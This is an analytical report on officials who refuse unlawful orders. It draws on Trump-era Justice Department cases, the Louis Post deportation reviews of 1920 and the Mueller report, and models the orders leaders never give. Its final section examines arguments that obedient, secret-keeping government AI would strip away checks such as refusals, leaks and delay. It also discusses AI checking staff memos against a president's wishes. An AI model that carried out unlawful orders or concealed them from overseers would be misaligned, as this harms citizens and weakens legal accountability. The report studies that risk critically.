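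In the Adams case, the department had to try several people before one agreed. Emil Bove, the acting deputy attorney general, sent Sassoon the order on 10 February 2025, three weeks after the new administration had put her in charge of the Manhattan prosecutors' office. He wrote that he had not assessed the evidence, and that the prosecution was interfering with the mayor's re-election campaign and ability to help with immigration enforcement. Sassoon refused in writing on 12 February and resigned the next day. Bove moved the case to the department's anti-corruption section in Washington, where more lawyers resigned. On 14 February he told those who remained to find someone to sign. Edward Sullivan, a veteran prosecutor, agreed, reportedly to spare his colleagues, and Bove signed as well.

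Judge Dale Ho could not force the department to prosecute, so he dismissed the case in April. He refused the department's request to keep the option of charging Adams again, because this would have made the mayor seem dependent on the administration's goodwill. Ho wrote that the arrangement looked like a bargain, but Adams and the department denied making one.

### The indictments of James Comey and Letitia James

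Erik Siebert was Trump's first choice to run the federal prosecutors' office for eastern Virginia. In 2025 he came under pressure to charge two of Trump's adversaries: Comey, who had refused to certify the surveillance programme in 2004 and later led the FBI, and Letitia James, the New York attorney general, who had sued Trump for fraud. Reason (2025) reported that neither Siebert nor his career prosecutors thought the charges worth pursuing. Siebert left on 19 September. The Washington Times (2026) says he resigned, while Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Demotes Virginia Criminal Chief as It Mulls Comey Case* reports that Trump forced him out for resisting.

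The next day Trump publicly told his attorney general, Pam Bondi, "We can't delay any longer". On 22 September Lindsey Halligan took over the office. She was a White House aide who had been one of Trump's defence lawyers and had never worked as a prosecutor. Three days later, only days before the legal deadline, she obtained an indictment of Comey for lying to Congress. In October she obtained an indictment of James for mortgage fraud. Both denied the charges. No other prosecutor presented the cases to the grand juries, the panels of citizens that decide whether to indict, or signed the indictments.

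On 24 November Judge Cameron Currie dismissed both cases, ruling that Bondi had no power to appoint Halligan. JURIST's *Criminal cases against Comey, James dismissed* (2025) explains that the attorney general may fill a vacant US attorney's post for only 120 days, after which the power passes to the district's judges. Siebert's temporary appointment had used up the 120 days by May. Currie therefore set aside everything that followed from Halligan's appointment, including the indictments.

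Reason argues that the resistance in Siebert's office caused this defect, because without it Trump would have had no reason to appoint Halligan, and she would have had other prosecutors working with her. A California ruling from October 2025 supports the second point. The judge found that Bill Essayli was unlawfully serving as acting US attorney but let the challenged indictments stand, partly because other government lawyers had signed them. If one of Siebert's career prosecutors had signed the charges against Comey, they might well have survived a challenge to Halligan's appointment, though Comey had other grounds to contest them.

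In defending the indictments, the government told Currie that a grand jury's decision is valid even if no authorised prosecutor signs it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Court Says Interim U.S. Attorney was Unlawfully Appointed*. On appeal, Bondi argued that any error was at most a "paperwork mistake" that she had since corrected by endorsing the indictments herself, as Burnson (2026) reports in *Bondi Seeks to Revive Criminal Indictments of Comey, James*. At the hearing in September 2026, two of the three appeal judges seemed to agree that the appointment had doomed the cases, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Appears Split On Reviving Comey, James Indictments*.

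Currie's ruling allowed the department to seek new charges. The deadline for charging Comey had passed, however, and her opinion strongly suggested that this would bar a new case against him, according to Talking Points Memo's *Comey and James Cases Dismissed Over Halligan’s Invalid Appointment*. The department tried to charge James again, but within weeks grand jurors had twice refused to indict her, as CBS News reported in *Justice Dept. appealing decision tossing James Comey, Letitia James cases*. Trump had no power over the grand jurors, although he could replace the prosecutors.

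The case is hard to grade. Currie ruled on Halligan's appointment, not on whether Trump could demand the charges. Siebert apparently thought the evidence was too weak, which is different from thinking the order was illegal. On the public evidence, the demand belongs in the bottom grade, and Halligan's acts belong in the top grade unless the appeal succeeds.

### Tax records and FBI agents

Replacement took longer to get results in two cases that required an agency to supply something. In February 2025 the Department of Homeland Security asked the IRS for the addresses of about 700,000 people it suspected of being in the country illegally. The acting commissioner, Doug O'Donnell, reportedly refused shortly before he retired. On 7 April Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent signed a data-sharing agreement himself, and O'Donnell's successor, Melanie Krause, decided to leave. In August the IRS handed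 over about 47,000 of the 1.28 million addresses that immigration officials had requested.

The government relied on a law that lets the IRS share some taxpayer information for criminal investigations. In May 2025 a judge found that the agreement was consistent with that law, and an appeals court left it in place in February 2026. But in November 2025 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly blocked the IRS from sharing data the way it had been. The law requires the requesting agency to supply the taxpayer's address, and she later found that the IRS had released data without a proper address about 42,700 times. An experienced tax official would probably have noticed blank address fields.

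Driscoll's refusal to dismiss agents who had investigated the Capitol riot also caused some delay. Bove demanded a list of the several thousand people who had worked on those cases. The FBI's acting leaders first sent employee numbers without names, and Bove accused them of insubordination. He said that agents who had merely followed orders had nothing to fear. The acting leaders sent the names on 6 February. Two weeks later Kash Patel, Trump's nominee, became director, which would have happened whatever Driscoll decided.

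Patel dismissed Driscoll in August, and Driscoll sued, alleging political retaliation. The department did not carry out a mass dismissal in February 2025, but it has since removed hundreds of people, including agents and lawyers who had worked on the Capitol riot cases or on the later investigations of Trump. That count comes from the *Fact Sheet on Todd Blanche's Devastating Leadership at the Justice Department* by Justice Connection, a group of former department staff that is strongly critical of the department's leaders.

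### The departures of November 2026

Three senior Justice Department officials resigned in the week of the 2026 midterm elections, and more followed. There is little evidence that all of these resignations were refusals. Senior officials often leave after a midterm defeat, according to Dunya News' *Two top Justice Department officials resign as post-election exodus accelerates* (2026), a Reuters story.

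Eisenberg, who led the National Security Division, resigned on 6 November. Todd Blanche, by then attorney general, announced that he had accepted the resignation, according to Raw Story's *DOJ resignations snowball as national security chief who drove Trump ‘bonkers’ quits* (2026). Dunya News reported that the reason was unclear. Kuo (2026), in *Three Top DOJ Officials Are Out*, cites a Bloomberg Law report that Blanche had ordered him to go, and adds that Eisenberg had resisted attempts to bypass the department's protocols. Kuo, a fierce critic of the administration, does not name an order that Eisenberg refused. If Bloomberg Law's report is right, Eisenberg was dismissed, but nobody outside the department can yet say whether an act went ahead because of it.

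The other two seem to have lost favour because they had not achieved enough. Harmeet Dhillon, head of the Civil Rights Division, had brought the lawsuits for state voter lists, and judges dismissed most of those suits. She said she had decided to leave weeks earlier and the White House had asked her to wait. Kuo relays another account from CBS News, in which Trump demanded her dismissal in October and department officials stalled until after the election.

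Jason Reding Quiñones, the US attorney in Miami, had led an investigation into whether former officials had conspired against Trump. One target was John Brennan, a former CIA director. A career prosecutor in Miami concluded that there was not enough evidence to charge Brennan and was promptly taken off the case, according to a New York Times report that Kuo cites. Strohm and Penn's *Justice Department Shakes Up Probe Into Alleged Trump Conspiracy* identifies Maria Medetis Long as the prosecutor who told Brennan's lawyers that she was no longer leading the investigation. Joseph diGenova, a longtime Trump ally, later oversaw it and resigned in September 2026. By November the investigation had not directly produced any charges. The department had found people willing to pursue the case, but it still needed enough evidence to persuade a grand jury.

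When asked about the departures, the department told Talking Points Memo that its mission was unchanged and that it had been lucky to have the people who were leaving (*Three Out From Trump DOJ After Midterms Shellacking*, 2026).

### How leaders get around a refusal

**Acting appointments.** The quickest way is to put someone in the post temporarily. Boente was already a Senate-confirmed US attorney, so Trump could lawfully make him acting attorney general in an evening. Finding a lawful substitute is harder when few confirmed officials are willing. States United Democracy Center's *The Trump Administration’s U.S. Attorney Strategy, Explained* describes a method that the second Trump administration used in several districts. The group files briefs against these appointments, but court rulings confirm the main steps:

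1. The attorney general appoints an interim US attorney, and the 120 days run out without a Senate vote.
2. If the district's judges choose someone else, the administration fires that person.
3. The department puts its own candidate back in charge under a different title.

In February 2026, judges in northern New York appointed Donald Kinsella, a former head of the office's criminal division. Blanche, then deputy attorney general, moved to fire him within hours, Talking Points Memo reported. Halligan had left her post in eastern Virginia in January. Judges there chose James Hundley to succeed her later in February, and Blanche fired him the same day.

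This method keeps the preferred person in the office but often fails in court. Halligan was the fourth of Trump's temporary US attorneys whom judges found to be serving unlawfully (Bloomberg Government, *DOJ Defense of Top Prosecutors Tees Up Debate for Supreme Court*). In New Jersey, after a judge disqualified Alina Habba, Bondi divided the job among three lawyers, and the same judge rejected that too (Talking Points Memo, *Pam Bondi’s US Attorney Gambit Smacked Down by Judge as Unconstitutional*). In August 2026 an appeals court ruled that John Sarcone was serving unlawfully in northern New York when he sent subpoenas to Letitia James, so his investigations of her could not continue (Hausmann, 2026, *Acting U.S. attorney was serving illegally when he subpoenaed Letitia James*).

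A leader can also leave the official in place and give the decision to someone else. Sandy kept his job and lost only the authority to sign, which the budget director had delegated to his post and could take back. Bessent could sign the tax agreement because the law gives the treasury secretary power over tax information, though the secretary normally leaves it to the IRS. Bove moved the Adams case from New York to Washington. Reassigning a decision is usually lawful and attracts little attention. It doesn't work where the law reserves the decision for an office outside the leader's control, as it does for certifying elections.

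**Hiring for loyalty.** The slowest method is to reduce the number of officials who might refuse. In May 2025 the government's personnel office told agencies to ask job applicants how they would help advance the president's executive orders and priorities. It later said applicants did not have to answer. In February 2026 it issued a rule that lets the president move an estimated 50,000 career posts into a category whose holders cannot appeal a dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. The government says the rule forbids loyalty tests and makes it easier to remove staff who obstruct an elected president's policies. These measures raise the probability that each official agrees, which the opening arithmetic set at 0.65. At 0.9, an act that needs the agreement of five officials would go ahead 59% of the time instead of 12%.

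### The president's right to choose subordinates

The main defence of all these replacements starts from Adam White's point that a president can execute the laws only through subordinates. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that presidents may remove executive officers they appointed with the Senate's consent. Voters can hold a president responsible for the Justice Department's decisions only if the president controls it. An attorney general who won't defend the president's policy also asks the country to accept her reading of the law over his. Jack Goldsmith, who had been ready to resign in 2004, criticised Yates at the time because she had not concluded that the travel ban was indefensible.

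This argument is a strong defence of the dismissals of Yates and Siebert. Sandy's case is also unobjectionable if we consider only who did the signing. Blanche made the same claim when he fired Hundley, the judges' choice for US attorney in the Eastern District of Virginia (EDVA). According to The Washington Times, he wrote, "EDVA judges do not pick our US Attorney. POTUS [the president] does". Federal law lets the president remove any US attorney, so Hundley's dismissal was probably lawful if Trump had approved it.

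But the right to dismiss an official does not include the right to appoint anyone as a replacement. The Constitution requires the Senate's consent for senior posts, and Congress decided who may fill a vacancy in the meantime. Currie applied a limit that Congress wrote, though Bondi argued that this enlarged the judges' power at the expense of the executive, to which the Constitution assigns prosecution. The department could have avoided the problem by asking the Senate to confirm someone. The right to choose subordinates also does not make an illegal act lawful. Duffey had the authority to sign for the budget office, but the hold on Ukraine's aid was still illegal.

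### What refusal still bought

In most of these cases the leader found a willing replacement within a week, much as Nixon did on the night he had Archibald Cox fired. No refusal stopped the act on its own. Sassoon and her colleagues left one after another over several days. As far as is known, they never made a joint threat like the one that led Trump to drop his plan to appoint Jeffrey Clark, and Bove appeared willing to lose them.

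The delays were mostly too short to matter by themselves. A few hours without a defence of the travel ban changed nothing for the people stuck at airports. In the tax data case, however, nearly six months passed between O'Donnell's reported refusal and the first large transfer, and people who moved house in that time were harder to find. Delay helped Comey most. The time limit for prosecuting his alleged offence ran out at the end of September 2025, so the resistance in Siebert's office left Halligan only days to get an indictment and no time to correct her appointment.

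Legal defects gave the people targeted more lasting protection. They arose because the leader had to use a replacement who was improperly appointed or didn't know the procedure. This protection depends on a defendant who can afford to fight and a judge willing to rule, and it works best for acts that have to pass through a court, such as prosecutions. Nobody could undo the weeks in which Ukraine went without the aid, and once an immigration officer has seen someone's address, a court order cannot undo the disclosure.

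The written record was useful when someone with the power to act read it. Sassoon described the alleged bargain with Adams in her letter before the department had filed anything, and Ho had the letter when he refused to leave the department free to bring the charges against the mayor again. Sandy's testimony helped the House impeach Trump in December 2019, but the Senate acquitted him. More records may come out now that Democrats have won both houses of Congress. Representative Jamie Raskin, who is likely to lead the House Judiciary Committee, has told departing officials to preserve their files and prepare to testify, according to Talking Points Memo.

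Despite these gains, the refusals and dismissals weakened the offices. Michael Ben'Ary, who led the national security unit in eastern Virginia, lost his job after a Trump ally wrongly accused him of resisting the case against Comey, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Upheaval in Virginia Hobbles National Security Unit*. His deputy, Comey's son-in-law, had resigned over the indictment. The unit had relied on experienced prosecutors to teach new ones, including when to restrain FBI agents from infringing civil liberties. According to Justice Connection, more than 16,000 people have left the department under Blanche, including a quarter of its lawyers. Many left for reasons unrelated to unlawful orders, but the next person to receive such an order will have fewer experienced colleagues to ask for advice.

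## Measuring the orders that were never given

Replacing an official takes time and can end in court, so a leader who expects a refusal may decide not to give the order. These cases produce no resignation letters or lawsuits, but they could account for most of the unlawful action that officials prevent.

The idea goes back to the political scientist Carl Friedrich, who in *Constitutional Government and Politics* (1937) described a "rule of anticipated reactions". When asked how much public opinion influenced foreign policy, Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, could think of only one case in which it had forced the Foreign Office to change course, a dispute over Venezuela. Friedrich thought Crowe had forgotten that officials discussed almost every day how Parliament and the public would react to their next move. Because they usually guessed right, they seldom had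 to reverse anything.

Friedrich concluded that if a group has visibly forced even one reversal, it probably influences many other decisions too. Applied to officials, this would mean that Elliot Richardson's refusal in 1973 was accompanied by many orders that presidents decided not to give. But Friedrich offered no way to count them, and the effect depends on how defiant leaders believe officials to be. Officials may be less defiant than their reputation, and Friedrich himself overestimated their defiance. Around the time Hitler took power, he wrote that Germany would remain a constitutional, democratic state with its professional civil service as the backbone, and in 1937 he admitted that the Nazis had made him look like a fool.

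### When a leader gives the order

Suppose a leader gains *G* if officials carry out an unlawful order, and loses *L* if they refuse and the failed attempt becomes public. If *p* is the chance that they comply, he expects to gain *pG* and to lose (1 − *p*)*L*. He gives the order when

*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or equivalently *p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

If an order is worth 10 units to a leader when officials comply, and the scandal when they refuse would do him 30 units of harm, he needs the chance of compliance to be above 30/40, or 75%. If he thinks it is 90%, he expects to gain 9 and lose 3, so he goes ahead. At 60% he expects to gain 6 and lose 12, so he drops the idea. If his party will defend him whatever happens, the scandal might do him only 2.5 units of harm. The threshold then falls to 20%, and he gives the order at both 90% and 60%.

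The refusals outsiders see therefore depend on the leader's caution as well as the officials' courage. A leader who gives an order only when he sees at least a 75% chance of obedience, and who judges those chances accurately, will be refused on at most a quarter of his orders, on average, even if officials would have refused nearly all the orders he dropped. If officials become more defiant, he drops more orders, so the refusal rate may not rise. It will rise if he accepts a lower chance of obedience, even though the officials have not changed.

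A leader considering an unlawful order cares about the chance of getting the act done, not the chance that the first official agrees. If he can try several people for one signature, he will usually succeed even in a fairly conscientious office, so the prospect of a refusal deters him less.

The model leaves out what can happen after officials comply. An official may leak the order, or a court may annul the act. A leader who fears this may drop an order he is sure officials would obey, and then the press or the courts deserve the credit. In practice he may not separate these fears from the fear of refusal, which makes the effect of anticipated refusal hard to isolate even with good records.

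More elaborate models include the officials' choices. Tiberiu Dragu and Yonatan Lupu model a leader who needs security forces to put down an opposition movement. Each agent's choice depends partly on what he expects the others to do, because refusing alone is dangerous if the regime survives. The same agents may therefore all obey or all refuse, depending on their expectations, and a leader who fears a mass refusal may never give the order. Similarly, for lawful presidential action, Mayer's *The Importance of Studying Things That Don't Happen* points to work by William Howell (2003) that takes account of limits on a president's discretion, which might make him reluctant to issue an order. These models help explain when leaders hold back, but not how often they do.

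### Two governments that look the same

Imagine two governments whose leaders each consider 100 unlawful orders. To keep the example simple, assume that every refusal stops the act.

| | Cautious leader | Reckless leader |
|---|---|---|
| Orders considered | 100 | 100 |
| Dropped for fear of refusal | 60 | 0 |
| Issued | 40 | 100 |
| Refused | 4 | 10 |
| Visible refusal rate | 10% | 10% |
| Blocked in total | 64 | 10 |

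Officials block more than six times as many acts under the cautious leader, but a researcher who counts refusals finds that officials refused 10% of the orders issued under each leader. Counting the orders issued doesn't reveal the difference either, because outsiders don't know how many each leader considered. If the reckless leader had considered only 40 orders, he would have issued all 40, officials would have refused 4, and the two governments would have looked identical.

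If a leader drops a share *d* of the orders he considers and officials refuse a share *r* of the rest, the total share blocked is *d* + (1 − *d*)*r*. With *r* at 10%, the total is 10% if he drops none, 55% if he drops half, and 91% if he drops nine in ten. Finding more cases of refusal improves the estimate of *r* but gives no information about *d*.

Replacement lowers the bottom of this range much more than the top. If replacements carry out half of the refused orders, the cautious leader's total falls only from 64 to 62, while the reckless leader's falls from 10 to 5. The earlier cases suggest that replacements often carry out well over half, at least where the leader can choose them.

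Officials might also have obeyed some of the 60 dropped orders. A leader might drop an order because he overestimates how likely his officials are to refuse, just as the students Milgram consulted overestimated how many of his participants would. Once he had tried a few such orders and seen them obeyed, he would feel much freer to give more.

### Why lists of cases overstate refusal

Public memory distorts the count in the opposite direction, because people remember refusals more than compliance. The refusals in Watergate's Saturday Night Massacre are famous, but few people have heard of the IRS official who passed on Billy Graham's tax information. Suppose officials receive 1,000 unlawful orders, refuse 50 and carry out the other 950. If the public learns of 40 refusals and 38 orders carried out, more than half of the known cases will be refusals, although the true refusal rate is 5%.

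Campaign groups' lists of resignations have this problem in an extreme form. CREW's *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest* names 72 US officials who left publicly in the early months of Donald Trump's second term after being asked to do something they believed was illegal or violated their oath. CREW, a watchdog group critical of Trump, compiled the list from resignation letters, news reports and other public information. It could not count people who left quietly or who obeyed similar orders.

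It is also hard to decide who belongs on such a list. Revolving Door Project's *The Would-Be Pawns Sacrificing Their Own Civil Service Jobs* aims to track resignations by career officials. Its latest entry in May 2026 was Brian Morrissey, the Treasury's general counsel, who left after the government created a $1.8 billion "anti-weaponization fund". But Morrissey was a Trump nominee, not a career official, and the timing of his departure does not show that he refused anything. Kathleen Clark (2021) found that officials who resigned in Trump's first term often gave moral reasons, citing policies and rhetoric they found repugnant. Officials can resign for such reasons without having received an unlawful order.

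A better method is to start with everyone who resigned. In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck studied senior American officials who left office between 1900 and 1970 and found that fewer than one in ten protested publicly. British ministers spoke out much more often, partly because they kept their seats in Parliament and could rebuild their careers there. The American figure suggests that lists of public protests may miss many officials who left over an order, though most of those who said nothing probably had ordinary reasons for leaving. This method still misses officials who stayed and complied, and it cannot detect orders that a president never gave.

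### Drafts that presidents never signed

Scholars of the US presidency long had the same trouble with executive orders, the written directives that presidents issue to the government. They studied the orders published in the official register, which, as Mayer points out, omitted the proposals that presidents abandoned. Andrew Rudalevige searched the budget office's archives and found 237 orders that officials had drafted but no president had issued, according to Notice & Comment. He compared them with a sample of more than 500 issued orders, going back to the 1930s.

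These files exist because drafts have to pass through several offices. Rudalevige (2020), in *Central Clearance as Presidential Management*, describes the usual steps:

1. A department or the White House sends the budget office a proposal.
2. The budget office asks every agency with an interest in it to comment, and negotiates changes.
3. The Justice Department checks the draft's "form and legality".
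4. The budget office sends the president the final text with a summary of any remaining objections.

Under a 1936 rule, a draft order that the budget director or the attorney general disapproved of could go to the president only with a statement of their reasons. The issued orders in the sample took a median of 33 days to complete the process, and one took 1,646 days (about four and a half years).

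The 237 abandoned orders are about a third of the total, but that fraction doesn't measure how often presidents abandon orders, because the issued orders are only a sample and the abandoned ones are only those that reached the budget office and left a file there. Many doubtful ideas never get that far. Charles Cooper, who ran the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel under Ronald Reagan, said that orders typically don't reach the drafting stage until lawyers have identified the legal problems and thought them through.

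The reasons for dropping a draft are often unrelated to the law. Late in Jimmy Carter's presidency, a White House aide wanted an order signed quickly, and a budget office lawyer told him that it didn't "look, smell, or read like an Executive order". Other drafts are weakened before they are signed. In January 1997 the Environmental Protection Agency sent the budget office a draft order on risks to children's health. Some 17 agencies and White House offices became involved, and Bill Clinton signed a weaker version in April. The agencies were bargaining over a lawful policy, so this is evidence that they can change what a president does, but not that they would refuse an illegal order. A review on Notice & Comment suggests that an unissued order can even be a sign of presidential power, since the president may have got the result he wanted another way.

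Presidents can also rush an order past the agencies. In February 1981 Reagan's staff sent departments a draft order giving the budget office control over new regulations. It went out at about 8 p.m. on a Friday, with comments due on Monday morning, a public holiday. When the departments' lawyers came to the White House on Tuesday to discuss it, they found that Reagan had already signed it.

Rudalevige has come closest to listing the orders leaders considered and what became of them, but his archive contains few of the kind relevant to this report. Nixon's demand for audits of his opponents, for example, is missing because it never went through the budget office as a draft.

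### Orders that stopped with an aide

The best evidence on such informal orders in a recent presidency comes from the 2019 report by Robert Mueller, the former FBI director who had been ready to resign in 2004. As special counsel, Mueller investigated Russian interference in the 2016 election and whether Trump had obstructed that investigation. He concluded that Trump's efforts to influence the investigation had mostly failed, largely because people around Trump did not carry out his orders or requests.

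In June 2017 Trump called the White House counsel, Don McGahn, and told him to have Rod Rosenstein, the acting attorney general for the matter, remove Mueller. McGahn let Trump believe he would call Rosenstein, but he never did, and he prepared to resign. That summer Trump also dictated a message telling Attorney General Jeff Sessions to confine the investigation to future elections. He gave it to Corey Lewandowski, a former campaign manager with no government job, who passed it to a White House official, Rick Dearborn, who did not deliver it. In early 2018, after newspapers reported the order to remove Mueller, Trump pressed McGahn to deny it, and McGahn refused.

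Only the last of these was an open refusal. In the other two episodes, the aides let the matter drop without telling Trump. The orders never reached Rosenstein and Sessions, so a survey of refusals at the Justice Department would have found none. These two episodes are not quite anticipated refusals either, since Trump did give the orders. But he did not then telephone Rosenstein himself, and he may have expected a refusal.

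Trump denied having told McGahn to get rid of Mueller. Mueller did not decide whether Trump had committed a crime, and Attorney General William Barr concluded that the evidence was not strong enough to show that he had. Mueller also examined only conduct that might have obstructed one investigation, and even that required subpoenas and about 500 witness interviews. Nobody has investigated as thoroughly how Trump's aides handled his other instructions, so these episodes cannot be used to calculate a rate.

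### Louis Post and the deportation warrants of 1920

Researchers can count blocked acts when every act needs its own document. On 2 January 1920, US Justice Department agents arrested about 3,000 suspected foreign radicals in more than thirty cities, many of them without warrants, according to 1914-1918-online. Attorney General A. Mitchell Palmer wanted to deport them quickly. He argued that defending the country justified the raids, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *100 Years Ago* (2025). But only the Labor Department could order a deportation. In March its assistant secretary, Louis Post, took charge while his superior was away.

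Post stopped the head of immigration, Anthony Caminetti, from recommending an outcome in each case, and read the records himself. He told Congress that this was the only legal procedure, according to the newspaper report *Post Offers His Defense*. By 10 April he had reviewed about 1,600 cases and dismissed 71% of them.

Later that month Post gave Congress his own totals, which appear in *Post Admits 263 Aliens Deported*. The department had issued 6,350 arrest warrants, of which agents had served about 3,000. It had cancelled 1,293 warrants and ordered 762 deportations. The share he blocked depends on which cases we compare with the cancellations.

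| 1,293 cancellations as a share of | |
|---|---|
| All arrest warrants issued (6,350) | 20% |
| Arrest warrants that agents had served (about 3,000) | 43% |
| Cases decided either way (2,055) | 63% |

The last figure is the most useful, because unserved warrants had not put anyone in custody and the pending cases were still undecided. Other counts differ, partly because they stop at different dates. 1914-1918-online says Post cancelled more than 1,500 deportation orders, while Roos, writing for History.com, says he nullified 70% of the orders and the government deported 556 people. These disagreements are small compared with the uncertainty about most other cases.

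The numbers survive partly because Post's enemies collected them. A government memo of 18 March 1920, in the file *Louis Freeland Post* (1920), lists his cancellations one by one. The first entry concerns a man from Rockford, Illinois, who had signed a statement that he belonged to the Communist Party. The local inspector and Caminetti had both recommended deporting him, but Post cancelled the warrant on 9 March. The American Legion, a veterans' organisation, separately counted 530 deportations ordered and 60 deferred from January to June, and used its tally to demand Post's dismissal (*Legion Asks President to Dismiss Post* (1920)).

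Some of the deportations Post cancelled would have been lawful, since he also spared people he considered "harmless but technically culpable". *Colyer v. Skeffington* concerned people whose only alleged offence was belonging to one of two communist parties. In June 1920 the judge found that the records of ten petitioners lacked due process (West, *Decision on the Habeas Corpus Petition of 20 CPA Members*, 1920). The Labor Department had decided to deport at least one of the ten, so its own review had not caught every defective record. An appeals court later disagreed with the judge about the Communist Party's aims. The people whose warrants Post cancelled had no reason to sue, so for most of them his own judgement is the only evidence that deportation would have been unlawful.

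Post succeeded because the law required the Labor Department to decide deportation cases and Palmer could not dismiss him. Members of Congress tried to impeach him, but he defended himself at a hearing in May, and the committee took no further action. His superior, William Wilson, also supported him. Most officials who receive an unlawful order are in a weaker position, so Post's 63% does not show how often they refuse. If Palmer gave up plans for more raids because he expected Post to release the people he arrested, nobody can count the arrests he would have made, even from Post's files.

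### What data would narrow the range

Nixon's tapes offer the best chance of measuring the share of orders a leader drops. Koncewicz used them to follow particular refusals. A researcher could instead draw a random sample of conversations and list every improper act Nixon proposed in them. For each one, the researcher would record whether he ordered it, whether anyone refused, and what reason he or his aides gave for dropping it.

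Suppose that 30 out of 200 such proposals, or 15%, were dropped for fear of refusal. If officials had also stopped 10% of the rest by refusing, then refusal or the fear of it would have stopped about 24% of the total. Allowing for sampling error in the 15%, that share would lie roughly between 19% and 28%, a far narrower range than 10% to nearly 100%. The main difficulty would be telling real proposals from outbursts, and the result would describe only one president.

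Complete logs of requests to a single office would help too. Since 1998, US law has required IRS employees to report any request from the president or White House staff to start or stop a particular taxpayer's audit. An annual count of those reports, with the outcome of each request, would at least show whether attempts are more common under some presidents. Fewer reports could mean that presidents had stopped trying or that employees had stopped reporting.

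Changes in job protection could also help test whether fear of refusal has been restraining presidents. If it has, unlawful orders should increase most in the agencies where the president uses the February 2026 rule to weaken protection for the largest number of career posts. Researchers could compare court findings against those agencies before and after the change, but the courts would miss many of the orders, and an administration might weaken protection in the agencies where it already planned to do more.

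Much of this research depends on records that may not survive. In April 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the Presidential Records Act, which requires presidents to preserve their official papers, is unconstitutional because it exceeds Congress's powers and intrudes on the president's independence. Just Security's *The Presidential Records Act is Constitutional* rejects that reasoning and notes that presidents have traditionally complied with the Act. According to Lawfare, the department has since made related arguments in a court filing. The budget office's files fall under a different law, so scholars may still be able to repeat Rudalevige's study for recent presidents. But notes of a conversation in which a president considered an order and dropped it would usually be White House records, which the Act covers.

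## What the record implies for replacing officials with AI

A leader who holds back unlawful orders for fear that officials will refuse might give them if AI systems did the officials' work. Several writers argue that replacing officials with AI would therefore remove an important check on governments. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, AI had not fundamentally changed how the US executive branch works by May 2026. The argument concerns systems that governments may adopt later, so the historical record provides evidence only on its assumptions about human officials.

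### The argument for concern

O'Keefe and colleagues, two of whom work at the Institute for Law & AI, list the reasons human subordinates resist. The law protects employees who refuse to break it, a later government may prosecute those who do break it, and employees have moral and political commitments of their own. An AI system would by default have none of these reasons, because its makers would optimise it to obey.

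They also expect fewer scandals to become public. People with access to the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War, released them, and Edward Snowden did the same with surveillance files in 2013. Engineers would build government AI to keep secrets, so officials might give it their most controversial work.

One of the three, *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025), argues that the main limits on presidents' control of the bureaucracy have been practical, not legal. Career staff can delay a directive, misread it or never hear of it. AI trained on a president's speeches and orders could check every memo against the president's wishes. Such checking would not require replacing any officials, and it would threaten quiet resistance most. The 2017 Brazilian survey offers some support for this, since officials whose superiors watched them closely were less willing to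 sabotage a policy.

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, compare civil servants to ballast because their numbers and long service make a government hard to redirect. They write that if AI ran a welfare programme, changing one instruction could make it favour one group over another. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that even dictatorships need people to staff their security forces, and that those people can refuse orders.

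Most of this is reasoning about incentives. Rozenshtein draws on his time as a junior Justice Department lawyer, and Kulveit and colleagues point to oil-rich states, which need less tax from their citizens and can more easily ignore them. None of these writers counts how often officials refused.

In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a recorded conversation with Rozenshtein, Goldsmith was very sceptical that the US government could build such a system within three to five years. Rozenshtein accepted that complete control was unlikely that soon, but argued that AI would only have to follow the president's wishes better than the present staff do, and that even a 10% more powerful executive would matter a great deal.

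### Which kinds of friction would survive?

If AI takes over an agency's drafting, sorting and sending, but the law does not change the agency's official positions, the effect on friction depends on the source of that friction.

| Source of friction | Example | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Required signature | Louis Post and the deportation warrants | Survives, but the signer may know less |
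| Independent office | Aaron Van Langevelde and Michigan's result | Survives if the office controls its own systems |
| Collective threat to resign | The Justice Department in 2021 | Weaker |
| Leaks and paper trails | Danielle Sassoon's letter about the Adams case | Fewer leaks, but records could improve |
| Slowness | The tax agency and the immigration addresses | Mostly disappears |

**Signatures.** An AI system cannot be attorney general. The charges against James Comey failed because Lindsey Halligan had no valid appointment and no other prosecutor had signed them. Using software to draft the indictment would not have fixed that. Rozenshtein also expects courts to keep requiring a person to appear for the government. But automation could leave the signer knowing less about the case. Post read the deportation files himself, whereas John Ashcroft certified the NSA's surveillance about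 20 times on the advice of one lawyer. An attorney general who relied on an AI summary prepared for the White House would be in much the same position as Ashcroft.

**Independent offices.** Trump could not dismiss Van Langevelde, and using AI to compile Michigan's totals would not have changed that. The risk comes from whoever supplies the system. If the federal government could alter a county registrar's software, the registrar would keep the post but might lose control of the work.

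**Threats to resign.** When officials threatened to resign in 2021, the president faced embarrassment, which AI would not reduce. He also faced an empty department, but capable AI could keep much of a department's work going. Software that works only through a computer could replace lawyers and clerks much sooner than it could replace police officers like those France relied on in 1942. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI eventually to automate much of the police and military too, which would remove the leverage that Brazil's army commander had in 2022.

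**Leaks and records.** Automation reduces the number of people who know about an order. If each person who knew had an independent 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 64% with 50 people (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) and about 10% with five. Records could improve, because an AI system can log every instruction it receives, including the kind that Nixon's aides gave by telephone. But the government would hold the logs, and the Justice Department already disputes the law that requires presidents to preserve their papers. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether engineers could design government AI to report abuses to Congress automatically.

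An AI system could have matched and sent in a day the addresses that the tax agency took nearly six months to hand over. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that, at that speed, courts would have no time to step in before the harm was done. The closest historical evidence is Robodebt, where even simple automation removed most of the human checks. But slowness also obstructs lawful policies, so voters would gain something from faster government.

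### Was there much friction to lose?

A sceptic can answer that most officials obeyed anyway, so replacing them with obedient software would have changed little in the following cases. Slovenia's local offices deleted about 26,000 names without a recorded refusal, and no refusal by a German official is known to have ended the wartime shootings. When Trump's officials refused to do something, he usually found someone else to do it within a week.

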